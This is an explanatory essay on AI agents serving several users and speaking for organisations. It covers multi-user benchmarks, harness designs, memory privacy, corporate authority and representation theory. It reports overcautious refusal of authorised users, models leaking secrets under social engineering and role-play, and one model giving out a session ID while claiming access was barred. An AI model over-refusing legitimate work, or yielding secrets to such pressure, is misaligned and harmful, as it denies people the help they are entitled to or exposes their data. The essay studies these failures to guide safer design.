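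Better scoring won't remove the problem in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a procedure involves no chance, allows people any preferences, and gives each person a best strategy whatever the others do, it must either let one person choose or limit the possible outcomes to two. Strict precedence lets Ana choose, and its advantage over weighting is that Ben gains nothing by overstating how much he wants Wednesday. He could still misstate facts, for instance by claiming that the cheaper seals are unsafe.

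People can also mislead a robot that watches what they do instead of asking them. Fickinger and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid, where two people each show a robot a route and the robot infers one set of preferences from both. When the two people's tastes differed sharply, the second person did better by showing a route he would not have chosen for himself. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can find such a misleading route quickly. They also point to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by feeding it extreme examples.

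Their remedy is to make people lose some of their own rewards if they mislead the robot. They call an arrangement "collegial" if people get enough of their rewards through their own actions while the robot is learning. Marlow could have Ben place his own orders for a month, from his own job's budget, while the agent observes. If he pays for express delivery every time just to teach the agent to do so, he runs out of money for parts.

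In the mathematical version, each person maximises

β × (reward from their own actions) + (expected reward from the robot's later action).

The number β is the weight the person gives to the first part. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and β is greater than M, honest behaviour is everyone's best strategy, because a misleading choice loses the person at least one unit of reward, multiplied by β, and gains at most M from the robot.

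A smaller β also helps. Under plurality voting with three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences give a voter reason to adapt her vote to the others'. That share falls to a ninth if β is 1, meaning she cares as much about her own choice as about the result.

The remedy is weaker for an agent that learns for one month and then buys parts for three years. Ben might willingly waste some of his budget in that month, since the agent's later orders matter far more to him. Marlow could keep the cost in place by permanently charging express delivery to Ben's job. Fickinger and colleagues don't model such payments, but the reasoning is similar.

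Honest choices also reveal only which option each person likes best. Suppose Corvo offers a Thursday delivery for £30. Ben values Wednesday, Thursday and Friday at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ana values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Thursday has the highest total, 0.8, but an agent that watched Ben and Ana order would never see either of them choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot hand control to each person in turn and carry out a choice only if that person has not made it before. Each person then has to pick their next favourite, which reveals how they rank the options. In a team chat, the agent could ask whether Thursday would do, though it would again have to rely on what people say.

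### Who should set the rule

Marlow, as the operator, has to set the weights or the order of precedence rather than leave them to the model, because they are decisions about how it runs its business. The developer's ranking of itself, operators and users doesn't help, since Ana and Ben are both users. If Marlow doesn't decide, the choice between them depends on what the model learned in training.

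Many researchers use seniority to settle conflicts between users because it is easy to score. Yang and colleagues rank their simulated users by authority, from interns to chief executives, but call the hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They think authority in real deployments should come from an explicit policy based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. A rule based on rank alone would let Ana choose the seals, even though Ben is the expert on them.

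Marlow could write a rule like this:

- Ben decides the part, the quantity and the date, and may spend up to £100 an order on delivery if a job would otherwise stop.
- Ana decides everything else about money, including general policies such as standard delivery.
- If one person's instruction would undo the other's and neither point above settles it, the agent places no order and asks both of them in the chat.
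- Neither can change this rule by telling the agent to. A director signs any change, and Ben and Ana both see it.

Under this rule, the agent pays the £90 and tells Ana why. The timing of Ana's objection also matters, because once the agent has placed the order, Marlow has an obligation to Corvo that an internal instruction doesn't cancel.

### How well models follow a stated rule

A rule is useful only if the agent follows it. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, to test whether models do, and the latest version of their paper covers 26 models. Each task states a fixed rule in the model's instructions, so the model doesn't have to work out fair weights.

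The first task presents instructions from two to ten people in a single turn. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to development of a new model, and an engineer asks for help continuing it. One part tests whether the model chooses the right instructions to follow. The model scores lower on this part if it accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. A second part uses requirements that a program can check, such as a 100-word limit, to test whether the response carries out the right instructions.

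In the second task, the model guards a secret, such as salary data, and has a list of the people who may see it. Some people who ask for it are not on the list, and they may falsely claim authorisation, insist the request is urgent or use role-play. The privacy score measures how often the model keeps the secret from unauthorised people, and the usefulness score measures how often authorised people get it.

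The third task is to schedule a meeting. In half of the 216 cases, participants state their availability at the start. In the others, the model has to ask for some of it.

These are the four models with the highest averages, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
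| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

The best models are good at choosing which user to follow, but they still do the task less accurately when users conflict. GLM-5.3's accuracy falls from 94.2 when users agree to 91.2 when they conflict, and GPT-5.6 Sol's falls from 94.2 to 86.8. Smaller models tend to lose more. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, drops from 86 to 62.

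On the second task, a model can protect a secret by refusing nearly everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaks, but it fails about 40 per cent of the users entitled to an answer. At Marlow, such an agent might refuse to tell Ana her own budget because Ben is in the chat. Claude Sonnet 5 serves more authorised users but leaks more often. GLM-5.3 does well on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable, though most of the models make it in one direction or the other.

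Some models also protect private information less reliably as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falls from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, drops from 98.6 to 77.8, and by the end it has leaked something in 36 per cent of conversations. GPT-5.2 stays at 100 throughout. Still, a firm that sees its agent refuse one forbidden question has learned little about whether it would refuse on the tenth attempt.

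Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, showed a strange version of this failure by applying an access rule to a vault but not to the information inside it. It refused a user access to the vault, then gave him a secret session ID after some social engineering, while still insisting that direct access was prohibited.

Scheduling meetings is the hardest task. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models the same participants and constraints, but had a single organiser answer for everyone from their calendars. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points across the four models. The timetable was no easier, so most of the difficulty seems to have come from keeping track of separate people. This fits the explanation that models struggle because they were trained to work with one user, but it doesn't prove it.

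The presence of other people can also help. When Yang and colleagues left GPT-5.2 alone with an unauthorised user, its privacy score fell from 100 to 68. When it was alone with authorised users, its usefulness rose from 60 to nearly 100. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked less when alone with the attacker. Marlow therefore can't test its agent in a private chat with Ben and assume it will behave the same way in the team chat.

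### Policy text and filters

If a model handles conflicts badly, the operator can try giving it clearer rules. Yang and colleagues tested a "policy manifest", which adds a verified list of the users, their roles and their authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. They also tested an "oracle gate", which removes all but the highest-ranking users before the model sees any messages. A real deployment couldn't use the gate in that form, but it shows what perfect filtering might achieve. The table gives accuracy in cases of conflict, before and after each change.

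| Model | Policy manifest | Oracle gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 → 68.0 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 → 81.4 | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 55.2 |

The manifest clearly helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Sonnet 4.5, while the other two changes are small enough to be chance. The gate greatly improved GPT-4o-mini's results but did not help Qwen3-30B, perhaps because the deleted messages contained context that the task needed. Adding policy text is therefore not a reliable fix, and operators should test it on the model they use.

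Marlow's rule gives Ben the final say on parts, although Ana outranks him. Yang and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in another experiment. They put job titles beside the authority levels, gave the most junior title the highest authority, and explained that authority depended on who owned the task. Three models were unaffected, but Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. An agent with that tendency might let the finance director choose the seals.

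All of these results come from invented cases, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the users in the second and third tasks. When the researchers replaced it with the weaker GPT-4o-mini but kept the same agents, success at scheduling fell by 3 to 28 points, while privacy scores changed little. The absolute meeting scores therefore depend on the simulated participants as well as the agents. Real colleagues may be clearer than the simulated ones, or they may be vaguer and less responsive.

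### Moving the rules outside the model

Permissions are facts that an operator already knows, so ordinary code can enforce them. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, apply this idea to several users at once. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its context and controls what it can do. Theirs has four parts:

1. The Gatekeeper, written in code, records what each user may see before any model runs.
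2. The Mediator, a language model, plans how to respond to each user under the given order of precedence. It cannot change that order.
3. A separate Worker, also a language model, writes to each user without seeing the other users' conversations.
4. The ComplianceChecker, again in code, inspects each reply. It replaces any that contains forbidden text with a refusal, and sends back replies that miss a checkable requirement.

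Fan and colleagues ran two of the Muses-Bench tasks on four models, with and without the harness. Scores here run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness | Accuracy under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.99 | 0.87 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.72 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.99 | 0.58 → 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.995 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.31 → 0.78 |

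Usefulness and privacy improved together. Most of the gain in usefulness seems to come from the separate Workers, since a Worker that talks only to an authorised user has less reason to refuse. The Workers alone did little for privacy. DeepSeek's privacy score before the final check was 0.932, hardly better than without the harness. The rest of the privacy gain came from the code that inspects replies, which never blocked a legitimate answer.

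The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the checker and the benchmark's scoring both look for exact matches to listed secrets, ignoring capitalisation. If the secret is "£412,000", a reply of "a little over four hundred thousand pounds" would pass both. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised leaks could get through. The accuracy scores have a similar weakness, because the checks that trigger a correction also produce the score. However, most of the improvement was present before any correction, so the correction process didn't cause it.

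The harness used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for), roughly 152,000 per case compared with 30,000, but took slightly less time because the Workers run in parallel. The experiments involved only text, with simulated users and no purchases or database changes. For Marlow's orders, the nearest equivalent is the purchasing service, which can already reject what the policy forbids.

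A harness can enforce a precedence rule, but it can't establish who should prevail. Fan and colleagues count accuracy under conflict only for the highest-ranking users. Average accuracy across all users stays below 0.18, even with the harness, because the rules require the agent to refuse so many requests from lower-ranking users. If Marlow enforced a bad precedence rule this way, Ben would be consistently ignored.

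### Keeping one user's information from another

The leaks that the ComplianceChecker caught suggest an earlier mistake. A Worker can hardly reveal a secret that isn't in its context, so some Workers probably had information their users were not allowed to see. Leaving that information out of their context would be safer.

This becomes harder when several people share an agent's memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that learns and saves one member's preferred crystallography methods. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises its notes and reveals the first member's unpublished project. This happens without any attack on the system, because the agent has no record of who was meant to know what it saved.

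*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 265 workplace scenarios for accidental leaks of this kind. It labels each fact by whether the task needs it and, separately, by which users may know it. A colleague planning a meeting may need to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. Every scenario can be solved without revealing anything improper.

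Even so, the best models often shared facts they should have withheld, especially when the facts looked relevant to the task. Giving each user a separate agent with separate data reduced these violations, largely because the agents shared less information overall, but they also completed fewer tasks correctly. Adding memory made agents better at using only appropriate facts, but they also shared more information with the wrong users.

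People don't fully agree on these boundaries either. Human judges matched the benchmark's labels for who may know a fact in only 81 per cent of cases. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) takes its privacy labels from individual survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. For example, Ben might not mind colleagues knowing about his dental appointment, while Ana might mind them knowing about hers.

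In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) proposes a rule that requires no judgement from the model. The system stores each item with its audience, the set of people who were present when the item was recorded. The item may enter the model's context only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience. In symbols, the condition is V ⊆ Aud(F), where V is the set of current viewers and Aud(F) is the audience of item F.

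Suppose Ana tells the agent privately that Marlow may replace Corvo in the spring. The audience is Ana alone, so the agent can use this information in her private chat but not in Ben's or in the team chat. If Ben announces in the team chat that the overhaul starts on the 12th, the audience includes both Ana and Ben, so the agent can use the date in all three chats. When the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public information.

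Tagging each memory with a user's name would not separate what Ben said privately from what he told the team, because both would carry the same tag. Filtering the reply comes too late, since the model has already read the private fact. Liu's design also stops a planted message from spreading beyond the people who were present when it arrived, although those people might still act on it.

In Liu's tests, no forbidden fact entered the context in any of 79 synthetic scenarios. That result follows almost directly from the rule, so it mainly confirms that the code works. The rule also blocks too much. If Ana and Ben each learn of a price rise in separate chats, the agent cannot mention it when they are together. The rule, applied literally, would even exclude Ben's request for seals from an e-mail to Corvo, because Corvo was not in the chat when Ben made the request. Marlow would need a step that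 releases only the details of an order.

Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant whose owner may see everything. Marlow would have to drop the owner's full access, or at least tell Ben that Ana can read what he says to the agent in private.

Confidentiality can also conflict with Ana's instructions. If Ben asks in his own chat for a year's supply of filters from Corvo, the agent no longer has the fact that would make it hesitate and will place the order. Ana should not rely on the agent to both keep her secret and act on it. She can lower the quantity the grant allows per order, so that the purchasing service rejects Ben's request without giving the reason.

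## Speaking for a group or an organisation

Marlow's agent serves two people when it weighs Ben's need for seals on Wednesday against Ana's wish to save £90, but it speaks for the company they work for when it writes "Marlow accepts" to Corvo. Marlow could accept an order that Ana and Ben both dislike, because the board agreed last year to buy all the company's seals from Corvo. Ana, Ben and everyone else in the team chat could also want the order without anyone having accepted it on Marlow's behalf.

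An agent that reads the whole chat has a good idea of what people want, and it can easily announce by mistake a decision that nobody has made. A statement about what the group wants can look like a statement about what it has decided, but the second is true only if the group has made a decision.

| What the agent writes | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "Ana and Ben would both prefer Friday" | Each of them has expressed that preference |
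| "Most of our engineers favour Corvo's seals" | Somebody asked the engineers, and more than half said yes |
| "Our board has approved the contract" | The directors voted for it under the board's own rules |
| "Marlow accepts" | Someone with the power to decide this for Marlow has accepted, or has authorised the agent to accept |

No count of opinions in the chat is enough for the last sentence. It needs a rule that makes someone's decision count as Marlow's.

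### Boards, quorums and offices

An English company gets that rule mainly from its articles of association, the document that sets out how it is run. The articles usually put a board of directors in charge and let a majority decide. They also set a quorum, the smallest number of directors who must take part for a decision to be valid. The board can then create offices, such as finance director, and give each holder part of its power.

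Suppose Marlow's board consists of Ana, Dev and Ruth, with a quorum of two. The board lets Ana approve purchases of up to £50,000, and she has delegated a small part of that authority to the agent. The agent can therefore truthfully say "Marlow accepts" about a £3,200 order for seals, even though Dev and Ruth have never heard of it.

Outsiders rarely see these arrangements, and companies don't always follow them. In *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a property company's articles required all four directors for a quorum, but one was never there. Another, Shiv Kumar Kapoor, ran the business alone as if he were managing director, and hired a firm of architects without proper authority. When the architects sued for their fees, the company argued that it wasn't bound by Kapoor's contract, but the Court of Appeal made it pay.

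Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for enforcing a contract against a company when the person who made it had no actual authority:

1. Someone represented to the outsider that this person had authority to make that kind of contract.
2. Whoever made that representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, or the relevant part of it.
3. The outsider relied on the representation in making the contract.
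4. The company's constitution did not prevent it from making such a contract or delegating the power to make it.

Buckhurst Park met the first condition through its conduct, because the board knew what Kapoor was doing and let him continue. This indicated to anyone dealing with him that he had a managing director's usual powers. The fourth condition now matters much less, because under the Companies Act 2006 a company generally can't escape a contract by relying on limits its constitution places on its capacity.

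The second condition is the most useful to Marlow. A company can describe someone's authority only through other people who have actual authority to do so. Corvo can probably rely on Ana if she tells it that the agent may agree maintenance contracts, but probably not on a new technician who says the same. However, if the agent agrees these contracts for six months while the board watches and pays the bills, Corvo could argue that the board has accepted the agent in that role, even if Ana's private record excludes such contracts.

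That argument would be less certain than the one Kapoor's architects made. Diplock's test depends on what someone in the position usually has authority to do. Businesses know roughly what a managing director does, but they have no comparable custom for an AI purchasing agent. Marlow can avoid the uncertainty by telling Corvo in writing which contracts the agent may make.

### Authors and actors

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Thomas Hobbes explains how a crowd of separate people can act as one. He calls someone who speaks or acts for another person an "actor", and the person who owns those words and acts the "author". An agreement that the actor makes with authority binds the author as if he had made it himself, "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further".

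Hobbes says that many people become one person when a single representative acts for them with the consent of each. The unity belongs to the representative, and the people represented remain many. A language model can make a group sound united without that consent. It can turn seven people's messages into a fluent paragraph that begins "We believe", even if the seven never agreed to let anyone speak for them.

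If the representative is an assembly, Hobbes takes the majority's voice as the voice of all, because opposing votes cancel out and only the majority's surplus is left. An assembly with an even number of members is therefore often "mute", because its votes can tie. Sometimes a tie still decides the question, as when a tied vote on whether to act now amounts to a decision to wait. If only Ana and Dev attend a board meeting and they disagree about Corvo's terms, the agent has no acceptance to send. It can tell Corvo that Marlow has not decided, but it must not break the tie itself by siding with whoever argued more persuasively by e-mail.

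Hobbes would probably not have made the company pay Kapoor's architects. He thinks that anyone who deals with a representative without knowing his authority does so at their own risk, and that if the authority is false, only the representative is bound. English law now puts more of that risk on the company. This suits AI agents better, because there is no point in suing the agent itself.

### Instructions and judgement

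Hobbes explains who owns a representative's words but not how the representative should choose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own view of what is best. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the classic modern treatment, argues that neither model is adequate alone. In her account, representatives need some independence in order to act, but the people they represent must also be acting through them. Representatives can depart from those people's wishes but owe them reasons for doing so, and a lasting conflict suggests that they have stopped representing them.

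Pitkin also denied that representing someone means imitating him. She imagines attending a financial conference for Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones himself would panic and probably choose badly, and she can hardly have a duty to do the same for him.

An agent that drafts a board's letter should be close to a delegate on the substance. If the directors have agreed to buy for two years at a fixed price, the agent should not offer three. It can use judgement about the order of the paragraphs and how politely to mention last month's late delivery. If it leaves out the complaint because it predicts that Corvo will react badly, it should tell the directors before sending the letter. The directors should still compare the letter with what they decided, rather than rely on the agent's account of the letter.

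### Spokespersons

In *Proxy Agency*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2017) explains how one person's act can count as a group's. In his simplest case, a group appoints a spokesperson by consensus and gives her a message. When she delivers it, the group has announced something. Her words count as the group's only if the group has authorised both her and the message and the audience can recognise that she is speaking in that role, so what she says in ordinary conversation does not commit the group.

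For Marlow's agent, this means that the board's approval covers only the text it approved. If the board approves a letter and the agent then adds "and we look forward to a long partnership", the board has not announced the addition. The audience's part is also easy to neglect, since Corvo's staff may be unable to tell a casual answer about next year's plans from an official one if both arrive from "Marlow purchasing agent" in the same thread.

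Most spokespersons have more freedom than this. Ludwig gives the example of a club that lets its president hire office staff. When she hires John Smith, the club has hired him, though the members never intended to hire him in particular and may not know they have. Proxies can also appoint further proxies. Marlow's board appointed Ana, for example, and she set up the agent. The more discretion each proxy has, the more Marlow can do without anybody at Marlow knowing, which is a reason to limit the agent to a narrow range of announcements.

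It is doubtful that an AI system can be a proxy in this sense. In Ludwig's account, a spokesperson accepts her role, and Miguel Garcia-Godinez's *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) requires both the proxy and the party represented to be capable of intentions. But Ludwig also allows that people can give an object, such as a royal seal, a function by agreement. A sealed letter can commit a king even though the seal has no intentions. Marlow and Corvo could treat the agent's messages the same way, as long as both firms accept that messages of a certain kind count as Marlow's.

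### When a majority gives two answers

A board's view can be unclear even when the board has clear rules and a spokesperson who obeys it. Suppose Corvo offers Marlow a two-year supply contract. Marlow's three directors agree that it should sign only if Corvo's parts are reliable enough and Marlow can afford the minimum order. They send the agent their views and ask it to draft a reply.

| Director | Reliable enough? | Affordable? | Sign? |
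|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

If the agent counts the directors' votes on each premise, Marlow thinks the parts are reliable and affordable, so it should sign, but if the agent counts their votes on the conclusion, Marlow should refuse. The results conflict even though each director is consistent and the agent has counted correctly, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

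If each director were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views, independently of the other directors, the problem would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. The figure approaches 25 per cent as the group grows. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent collective judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all members equally and decides every question by the same rule.

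Voting on the premises gives Marlow reasons that fit its decision. If Corvo asks why Marlow signed, the agent can truthfully answer that the board found the parts reliable and affordable. But the board would sign a contract that two of its three directors oppose. Voting on the premises also gives Ana a reason to vote tactically. If she claims to doubt the parts, the first premise fails by 2 to 1 and the board rejects the contract, as she wanted.

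Voting on the conclusion follows the majority's wishes about the contract itself, and it is how boards normally pass resolutions. But it leaves the agent with no reason that a majority supports when Corvo asks for an explanation. Ana refused because of the money and Dev because of the parts, and a majority rejected each reason. If the agent writes that Marlow can't afford the contract, it invents an opinion for the company, and Corvo might offer a smaller minimum order, which would still leave Dev opposed. The agent can instead write "The board decided not to proceed", which is less helpful but true.

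A model asked to "summarise the board's position" will use one of these methods without disclosing which, perhaps depending on whether the directors wrote more about their reasons or their verdicts. Marlow's board should choose the method itself, preferably before anyone votes, because afterwards each director will know which method gives the answer they want.

### Drafting statements that people will accept

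Much of the research on AI and groups tests whether a model can write something that everyone will accept, rather than using votes on fixed questions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in Britain and put them in small groups to consider questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Each person typed an opinion, and a language model with 70 billion parameters used the opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, and the system chose the one with the best score for the group.

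The group score comes from a family of formulas used in welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement, and α sets how much the formula penalises inequality. In this version, α can be any number from 0 up except 1. Suppose three people would score one statement 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5. When α is 0, the formula is a simple average, so the first statement gets 5.3 and the second gets 5. When α is 2, the first gets 3.8 and the second still gets 5. As α grows, the lowest score counts for more. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the formulas they tried, and they used the average in their main results.

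The people whose opinions went into the statements also rated them. They preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion by another group member 65 per cent of the time, although those members had not been trying to write a compromise. In 40.8 per cent of rounds where the group began divided, the model produced at least one statement that every member agreed with, if only somewhat, so a committee that needs unanimous consent would still have failed on most of its divisive questions.

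One of the paper's randomly chosen examples shows how a statement can hide dissent. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One clearly wanted lower limits, another wanted some of the lower limits reduced, and the third thought them mostly fine. The model wrote, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate," then added points about enforcement and pollution. The first person may have found this tolerable, but "we believe" attributes to him a view he had rejected a few minutes earlier.

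The researchers also silently left out some members' opinions. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about as highly as everyone else did. If the agent leaves Dev's comments out of a letter it drafts, Marlow's other directors can't expect to tell from how well the letter is written.

Several of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine, which also revises its statements after group members criticise them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that its 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view. The comparison with mediators is stronger evidence than a comparison with individual opinions, because the mediators had the same task as the AI. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can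 AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that little empirical work has tested whether language models help with deliberation.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes treating each token of text as a public decision and choosing tokens to balance the members' interests fairly, instead of scoring finished drafts. This might make the process easier to verify, but the members would still have to read the result and agree to it.

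### Several statements instead of one

A few clear statements may serve a deeply divided group better than one vague one. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a method for producing such statements and, in August 2024, tried it on American opinions about abortion. They surveyed 100 people and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. The system first looked for a statement that at least 20 people would rate highly, assigned 20 people to it and set them aside. It then repeated this with the remaining 80, and so on until it had five statements.

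If 20 or more of the 100 people would all rate some possible statement "very well" or higher, the method is mathematically guaranteed to assign at least one of them a statement they would rate that highly. The guarantee assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-level scale, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

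Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of hardship. In a second survey, of 100 new participants, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The researchers had assigned people to statements to make the average rating as high as possible. The original 100 never saw the statements written from their answers, so the result doesn't show that they endorsed them.

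*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) develops the approach further with a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). Marlow's directors could use something similar to see where they differ before a vote. Its output would not work as a reply to Corvo, which needs one answer about the contract.

### Digital representatives

Another approach uses models to stand in for individual members during part of the discussion. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained such models using records of 2,290 participants in Britain who had written opinions, read an AI mediator's draft consensus, and criticised it so that the mediator could revise it. The digital representative wrote only the criticism, based on the person's real opinion, the question and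 the draft.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative is good enough if the group ends up, on average, with outcomes of equal value to the participants, even if it doesn't copy a person's exact words. With trained representatives, the final statements were worth about as much to the participants as those based on human criticism, even when models replaced everyone in the group. Untrained models did noticeably worse.

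The measure can still miss serious failures. One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model left out this objection, writing that it agreed with the draft and thought it captured the nuances well. The larger model kept the objection. Replacing just one person's criticism changed the final statement fairly little, even when the substitute was poor, apparently because the mediator tended to ignore outlying comments. A bad representative could therefore go unnoticed, and the mediator might also ignore a real person's unusual objection.

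No participant approved what a digital representative wrote or the resulting statement. Instead, one model estimated how much participants would agree, and another compared the texts. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test, and they intend the representatives for simulations, not as substitutes for accountable people. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) cites their work as a 2023 workshop paper, so it is older than its date suggests.

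*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of simulated people, each anchored to particular beliefs, ended in agreement more often than the human groups they were meant to reproduce. The effect may differ for matters of taste or policy, but the paper advises against using untested simulations as evidence of how far real people would agree, because minority views may disappear.

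If Dev misses a board meeting, a model trained on his old e-mails might predict his vote correctly, but the prediction would not be a vote, because Dev hasn't authorised the model. On Ludwig's account, you act through a proxy only if you have authorised them. Otherwise they merely act in your name, as a court-appointed guardian does for a child. Pitkin would not accept imitation as enough either. If Dev always underestimates delivery costs, a faithful copy would repeat the mistake, whereas Dev might have listened to Ana at the meeting and changed his mind.

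### Approving the board's letter

Marlow can have an agent draft the reply about the supply contract without letting it decide what the board thinks. The directors vote on the resolution "Marlow will sign", and the company secretary records the result. The agent drafts from that record, using the directors' e-mails only for background. Every director then sees the exact text, including any stated reasons, and those with authority approve it under the board's rules. A director's failure to reply counts as approval only if those rules allow it.

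The agent sends the approved text unchanged, from an address Marlow uses only for official decisions, and states that it writes on behalf of the board. It needn't tell Corvo that the vote was 2 to 1, but it must not call the decision unanimous. If Corvo replies with a question the letter doesn't cover, the agent can repeat what the board approved or take the question back to the directors. It can skip these steps for forty seals, because the board already authorised Ana to buy them.

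## Making promises and releasing them

When Marlow's agent tells Corvo that "Marlow will pay by the 30th," it makes a promise that Corvo can insist Marlow keep, whereas "The board decided not to proceed" only reports what has happened. The agent makes promises all day, to colleagues as well as suppliers. Most are small, such as booking a delivery slot, chasing an invoice, or sending Ana the cost report on Friday. Eventually, someone will tell the agent that it no longer needs to do one of these things.

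### What a promise gives the other person

The philosopher J. L. Austin treated promising as something a speaker does by saying certain words in the right circumstances, like placing a bet. John Searle developed the idea, and philosophers call such utterances commissives because they commit the speaker to a future action. A promise commits the speaker to someone in particular. Everyone has a duty not to injure Ana, but only someone who has promised her a report owes her one.

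According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), H. L. A. Hart thought that a person who is promised something gains "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor in that one matter. David Owens argues that people often want this authority for its own sake. If a colleague promises Ben a lift home, Ben can require the lift, and that authority is worth something to him beyond knowing how he will get home. He can also release his colleague from the promise if he decides to walk.

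Other philosophers explain the obligation differently. Stephen Darwall bases it on the authority that people already have to make demands on one another, and says that a promise, like a gift, takes effect only if the other person accepts it or at least doesn't refuse. Margaret Gilbert considers a promise a joint commitment by both people. T. M. Scanlon derives the obligation from a duty not to lead people to expect something and then let them down, but his principle frees the promisor if the other person consents. An agent's designer can therefore build in a power of release without choosing between these theories.

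Hobbes noticed that this power makes promises to oneself peculiar, since "he that can bind, can release". An agent can likewise release itself from its own plans. Singh explains in *Commitments for MAS* that older AI research used "commitment" for a single agent's attachment to its own belief or course of action. If Marlow's agent has only put the cost report on its own task list, it can drop the task when something more useful comes up. But once it has told Ana that she will have the report on Friday, it needs her agreement to drop it.

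### Promise, forecast or message from Marlow

It is not obvious that software can make a promise. When an agent writes "I'll send you the cost report on Friday," it might be predicting what the system will do, or passing on a promise from Marlow, rather than making a promise of its own.

The argument for treating the promise as the agent's own is that promises are public acts. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) describes a "social" account of messages between programs, in which sending a promise commits the sender to the task. Anyone who saw the message can check whether the sender did the task, without knowing anything about its intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a similar argument that if an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, the same words from the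 same loudspeaker should also be an assertion when a computer produces them.

Speech acts such as promises, however, seem to need a speaker with intentions, which a language model may lack. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the further problem of whether a machine-learning system can follow a norm or only behave in line with it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view that commissives, the speech acts that commit a speaker to future action, are unsuitable for language systems because these systems cannot follow through beyond a given interaction. That objection is weaker for an agent with a scheduler, which will run again at a set time, though even that agent has nothing to lose if it breaks a promise.

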